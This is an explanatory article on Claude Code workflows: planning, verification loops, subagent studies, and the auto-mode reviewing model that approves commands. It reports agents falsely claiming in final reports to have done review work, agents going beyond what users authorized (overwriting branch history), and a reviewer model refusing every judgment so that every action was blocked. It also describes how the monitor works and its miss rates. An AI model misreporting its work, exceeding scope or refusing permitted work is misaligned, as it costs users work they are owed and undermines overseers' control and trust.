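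Plans are much less useful when people don't read them properly, which Felder and colleagues found is common. Of the ten practitioners they interviewed beforehand, six skimmed plans or limited the time they spent on them, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. One had got into the habit of pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Waypoint didn't clearly solve this. Developers were more willing to let the agent go ahead with a Waypoint plan, but they scored no better on a quiz about the code and the plan.

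In February 2026, another developer, Boris Tane, adopted a stricter rule than Cherny's, under which Claude writes no code until Tane has approved a written plan. The rule ensures that tasks that turn out to be harder than they looked still get planned. But eight minutes of review is a lot for a change that takes one minute to check afterwards, and several of the interviewed practitioners sent small changes straight to the agent for that reason. Cherny's looser habit of planning most sessions seems the better default, with Tane's rule reserved for work that is hard to undo.

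### Cherny's advice to delete it all

Cherny said in the February interview that plan mode "probably has a limited lifespan" and, according to the machine-generated transcript, guessed that it would end "maybe in a month". Claude Code could already enter plan mode by itself, and his team was trying to make it do so whenever a person would want it to. Six months earlier, he had to watch Claude even after agreeing on a plan. By the time of the interview, he had to watch only until the plan was good, and he thought the next step might be not having to watch at all.

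The one-month forecast was too optimistic, since Claude Code still had its plan mode when Felder and colleagues tested it with a later model. The longer forecast is plausible where a plan is used to check that the model has understood the code, because a better model needs less checking. But a team also uses a plan to settle what it wants, and no model can work out from the code that deleted bookmarks should stay recoverable for 30 days if nobody has decided it yet. In July, according to Huxiu, Cherny recommended giving the model a goal, constraints, a definition of done and a way to check its work. This amounts to a short plan written by the user, which can include such decisions.

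He gave this advice on stage at the startup investor Y Combinator the day after the release of Opus 5, which Forlini (2026) reported on 24 July in *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5*. Huxiu published a Chinese version of the talk a month later, so it can be misdated to August. Cherny also told Claude Code users to delete their CLAUDE.md, hooks and skills (instruction files that Claude loads only when a task calls for them) every six months. They should then work without them and restore an instruction only when the model repeatedly fails at the same point. In *Delete your CLAUDE.md*, charliehills followed this advice and began deleting more than six months of instructions, "written one bad session at a time".

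This was less of a reversal than it sounded. In February Cherny had already told people with an overgrown file to delete it and start again, because each new model needs fewer instructions. He estimated that additions built around a model improve its performance by 10 to 20%, until the next model wipes out the gain. His threshold for adding a rule did rise, from one mistake in January to repeated failures in July.

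His main evidence was that Anthropic had cut more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that come with the product, for Opus 5 and another new model, and reported no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. This is good evidence that better models no longer need general advice on how to write code, but little evidence about whether they need a team's own conventions, which coding evaluations aren't designed to measure. Anthropic can also delete its instructions one line at a time and measure the effect, while most teams would have to rely on their impressions.

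In July Cherny also urged teams to write down all their domain knowledge for agents. Taken literally, the two pieces of advice would have a team document everything it knows and throw the documents away twice a year. They fit together much better if the team deletes corrections and keeps facts. "Don't write long comments" corrects a habit that the next model may not have. One practitioner told Felder and colleagues about a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction mentioned only in another team's wiki, which a smarter model would be no more likely to guess.

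Anthropic's article, published the day before the talk, supports this reading. It rejects as a myth the idea that CLAUDE.md should hold every practice Claude might need. It recommends a short file made up mostly of "gotchas", the surprises in a codebase, with the rest in separate files that Claude opens when they are relevant. A team can then write down a great deal without loading it all into every session. But Anthropic suggests skills as one place to keep that knowledge, and skills are on Cherny's list of things to delete, so some of the conflict remains. The conflict does little harm in practice if the files are in git, because a team can restore them.

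Waiting for repeated failures before deciding on a rule makes sense for formatting or comments, where a mistake takes a minute to fix, but not for a rule that protects the production database. Claude might go months without breaking such a rule, so a trial without it would suggest that the rule is unnecessary, and the first failure could do serious damage. The rule belongs in a hook or a permission setting, which can block the command outright, rather than in CLAUDE.md, which the model can ignore. A team should keep those hooks and settings whenever it clears out its instructions.

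## Letting Claude check its work, and setting what it may do unasked

Cherny wants Claude to run the code it writes, because even a good plan doesn't show whether the finished code works. In the last of the thirteen posts, he wrote that giving Claude a way to verify its work improves the quality of the result "2-3x". The figure is an experienced user's impression. He gave no measurement and didn't define quality, so it could refer to fewer bugs, faster review or something else.

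Verification here is a loop in which Claude changes the code, runs it, reads the result, fixes what went wrong and runs it again. Suppose Claude is adding a search box to a website. The quickest check is a single command, such as the one that builds the site. The build fails because Claude misspelled a function's name, so Claude corrects the name and builds again. Next it runs the test suite, a collection of small programs that compare the site's behaviour with what its developers expect. The site crashes when one test submits an empty search, so Claude fixes the bug. Finally, Claude opens the site in a browser and types a query. The results are correct but hidden behind the menu, a problem the tests would have missed unless somebody had written one for it.

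Cherny has Claude do this last kind of check on every change he makes to Claude Code's web version. Claude opens the page through a Chrome extension, tries the interface and keeps revising until it works and feels good to use.

### Keeping Claude from finishing early

Claude Code normally ends a task when the model judges it done, and that judgement can be wrong. One of Cherny's subagents, verify-app, therefore has detailed instructions for testing Claude Code end to end. Another, code-simplifier, should run before the final tests, since a simplification can break something that worked.

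For very long tasks, Cherny chooses among three options. He can ask Claude to have a background agent check the work at the end, which is easy but relies on Claude remembering to do it. He can use a Stop hook, which runs automatically whenever Claude is about to finish and can send it back to work with a reason. Or he can use the ralph-wiggum plugin, based on a technique by the developer Geoffrey Huntley. Each time Claude tries to finish, the plugin gives it the original prompt again, until Claude writes an agreed phrase or reaches a maximum number of rounds.

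The plugin is the weakest check of the three because Claude itself decides when to write the phrase. More rounds give Claude more chances to notice a mistake, but they provide no new information about whether the code works unless the prompt also tells Claude to run the tests.

### Does an agent know when it is done?

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) provides the best evidence that agents stop too early. The researchers had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, on tasks from the ProgramBench benchmark. The agent gets the documentation and a working copy of the original program (the reference program), which it can run on any input. The researchers score the result with tests the agent never sees, so the agent has to decide for itself when the program is complete.

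On atlas, a database tool, a single agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stopped with 47% of the hidden tests passing. The researchers then added one instruction to its prompt, which was to try out the whole reference program before writing any code, record the exact outputs, and check its own version against them before finishing. This raised the score to 75%. Letting the agent start parallel subagents instead raised it to 77%.

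The researchers also read 17 single-agent runs on seven hard tasks, and every one ended right after a check passed. The checks were too narrow. On skeema, another database tool, for example, the agent's own tests never connected to a database.

Atlas is a flattering example, though. The averages for 16 hard tasks show a smaller benefit, which mostly disappears with newer models:

| Model | Single agent, hidden tests passed | Change with the instruction | Change with subagents | Extra cost of the instruction | Extra cost of subagents |
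|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | +6.7 points | +8.8 points | +50% | +275% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | +0.8 | +6.0 | +5% | +291% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | −1.5 | +2.8 | −9% | +176% |

Even with GPT-5.6 Sol, the median gain from the instruction was only 1.3 points, so a few tasks like atlas account for much of the average gain. GPT-6.1 Sol works longer before it stops and reached 88% on atlas without the instruction. With the instruction, it compared its program with the original less often, a median of 10 times per task, down from 19. An instruction that corrects one model's bad habit can be useless or even harmful for the next model, which supports Cherny's later advice to delete old instructions and see what happens.

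These results fall well short of "2-3x". On atlas, the instruction multiplied the number of passing tests by 1.6. The gain looks larger when measured by failures, which fell from 53% to 25%, but across the hard tasks the same model's score rose by only about 12%. The comparison is stricter than Cherny's, though, because the single agent could already run both programs at any time. Cherny's advice is aimed at agents that can't run their code at all, which would presumably do much worse.

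Most projects also have no reference program. Lyu and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on four hard tasks from NL2Repo, a benchmark that supplies only a written specification. The model scored lower on all four when they told it to check every example in the specification. An agent can run a working program to get the right answer for any input, but a specification covers only the cases somebody wrote down.

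### What subagents add

Parallel subagents are an expensive way to get more checking. Lyu and colleagues found that, on randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. With GPT-5.6 Sol, two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points, so few users would notice the gain. A single agent did as well or better for the same money.

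A small replication on Claude Code with Opus 5.5 gave similar results. Over ten ProgramBench tasks, subagents raised the average from 90.7% to 95.5% at about three times the cost. Over ten NL2Repo tasks, the average fell from 94.4% to 90.5% with subagents, because of one task. On atlas, a single agent stopped after an hour at 81.7%. It reached 91.5% when told to probe the reference program first, and 91.1% when the researchers kept it going for four hours, much as ralph-wiggum would. The researchers ran each setup only once per task, so these differences could partly be luck.

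In the same study, agents that restarted with an empty conversation improved faster over the next hour than agents that resumed the old one in all six comparisons, although their final scores were usually close. The researchers tested this only on OpenAI's Codex. Huntley's original technique starts a new session each round, while the plugin stays in the same one, so the original may work better when progress has stalled.

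Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, found much larger differences. They ran Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code on 354 tasks, with and without subagents. On the benchmark with the longest tasks, Claude Code with Opus 5 solved six of 28 tasks with subagents and two without. On 100 short bug fixes, it solved 59 with subagents and 83 without. Subagents raised average token use to between 1.41 and 3.31 times the original level, depending on the agent, and the work usually took longer.

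Both studies suggest saving subagents for long, hard tasks. Their results differ on easier ones, perhaps because Li and colleagues switched on a Claude Code feature that organizes subagents in successive stages. In the smaller replication, Claude could decide for itself whether to use subagents, and it started at most two on six of the ten ProgramBench tasks. In the larger study, Claude Code used nearly all of a 40-minute limit on ProgramBench and passed under 2% of the tests, with or without subagents, so those scores mostly show that it ran out of time.

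Neither study tested a subagent like verify-app, which only tests finished code. In the closest case, a security task, a subagent discovered a mathematical requirement in time for the main agent to correct its solution. But Li and colleagues picked that case from runs where subagents had helped, so it doesn't show how often a second opinion is useful. They also describe a subagent that unknowingly worked with the wrong test files because another subagent had replaced them in a shared folder, so a checker needs its own folder. It should also return the test output along with its verdict, since Lyu and colleagues cite research in which agents claimed in their final reports to have done review work that their transcripts didn't show.

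### When the tests pass and the user is unhappy

A check helps only if it measures something the user cares about. Tests rarely measure whether the code will be easy to change later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 problems divided into 196 stages. At each stage, the agent had to add features to its own earlier code without seeing the tests or knowing what would come next.

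The researchers measured how far complexity had piled up in a few functions, which they call structural erosion. Each function gets a weight:

weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity is one plus the number of points where the code can branch. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. If a program has one 100-line function of complexity 20, which weighs 200, and ten 25-line functions of complexity 4, which weigh 20 each, its erosion is 50%.

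Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. It also rose in 53% of the 473 open-source repositories used for comparison, but about five times more slowly. In one run by Opus 4.7, a program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The best agent, GPT-5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of the stages. The score is strict because each stage repeats all the earlier tests, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. Without the repeated tests, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of the stages.

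A 240-line function can pass the same tests as a tidy one, so a loop that ends when the tests pass gives Claude no reason to tidy up. A separate clean-up step like code-simplifier could help, but SlopCodeBench tested only instructions in the prompt. When the prompt listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages it passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across the models, such prompts did little to slow the decline from one stage to the next. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, so current ones may do better.

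*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) examines how users react to an agent's work, using almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. The first version of the dataset came out in April 2026. In the larger autumn version, Claude Code users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Claude asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

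Most users seem to get roughly what they want after a few rounds, so the 46% isn't a failure rate. A language model labelled the prompts, and it also rated 87.5% of the sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success. The developers were early adopters, and their median turn lasted about 20 seconds, far shorter than Cherny's long tasks. Still, the 46% figure suggests that an agent often finishes before the user is satisfied. Better checks should prevent many of the failure reports, but they would help less when the code works and the user wanted something else, which is easier to settle in the plan.

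Baumann and colleagues also ran a security scanner on the code. It found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in code written almost entirely by agents, and 0.12 in code written almost entirely by people. Claude can run a scanner like any other command, so a team concerned about vulnerabilities can have it do so before it finishes.

### Commands Claude may run without asking

Claude has to run commands to check its work, and in January Claude Code asked permission for most of them by default. If Claude ran the tests ten times, the user might have to approve them ten times. For ordinary work, Cherny uses the /permissions command to approve in advance the commands he knows are safe in his environment, and he shares most of the list with his team. Claude still has to ask about anything else.

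One broad entry can make such a list unsafe. A rule that approves every Python command, rather than a single test command, allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data over the network. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that rules this broad are common.

On very long tasks, Cherny sometimes turns off permission prompts with --dangerously-skip-permissions, but only inside a sandbox. Anthropic's documentation describes Claude Code's own sandbox, which uses the operating system to restrict the files and network connections that Claude's commands can reach. Claude can then work freely within those limits, and a mistake should do no damage outside them. But a strict sandbox interferes with Cherny's other habits, because Claude needs network access to query BigQuery or post in Slack. Each connection the user allows is another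 way for a mistake to do damage outside the sandbox.

### A model that approves the commands

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model reviews Claude's actions in place of the user. In August Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, but left it optional for Enterprise and API customers.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode decides what Claude may do without asking. Claude can read files and edit those in the project without review. Most other actions, including shell commands the user hasn't already approved, go to a reviewing model, which first applies a quick filter with instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons about it at length and makes the final decision. It sees the user's messages and Claude's commands but not Claude's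 explanations, so Claude can't persuade it to approve an action. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode asks the user to step in.

The case for auto mode is that people don't read the permission prompts. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of them. It also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw a prompt for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. People may be more careful with their own code, since the testers had nothing of their own at risk. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 prompts. By contrast, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, which suggests that they would do better to focus on reviewing plans, as Cherny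 does.

Auto mode has more trouble when Claude is trying to help but goes further than the user asked. In March it missed 17% of 52 real cases like this and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let Claude overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer, so the current miss rate may be lower.

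Users can probably help the reviewing model by saying exactly what they allow. In *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), researchers gave the reviewing models of Claude Code and two other products an explicit statement of what the user had authorized. All three missed fewer unauthorized actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. Using a stronger reviewing model, Opus 5.5, did not bring the same improvement. It refused to judge any of the 197 Claude Code actions that reached the detailed review, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

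Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A sandbox is also still useful with auto mode, because it limits the damage from whatever auto mode misses. Both precautions matter more as the number of agents grows. Suppose one session in 1,000 attempts something destructive and auto mode misses 17% of those attempts. Someone running ten sessions a day would have one miss about every 19 months on average. With 1,000 agents a day, as Cherny reported for some days in June, there would be one about every six days.
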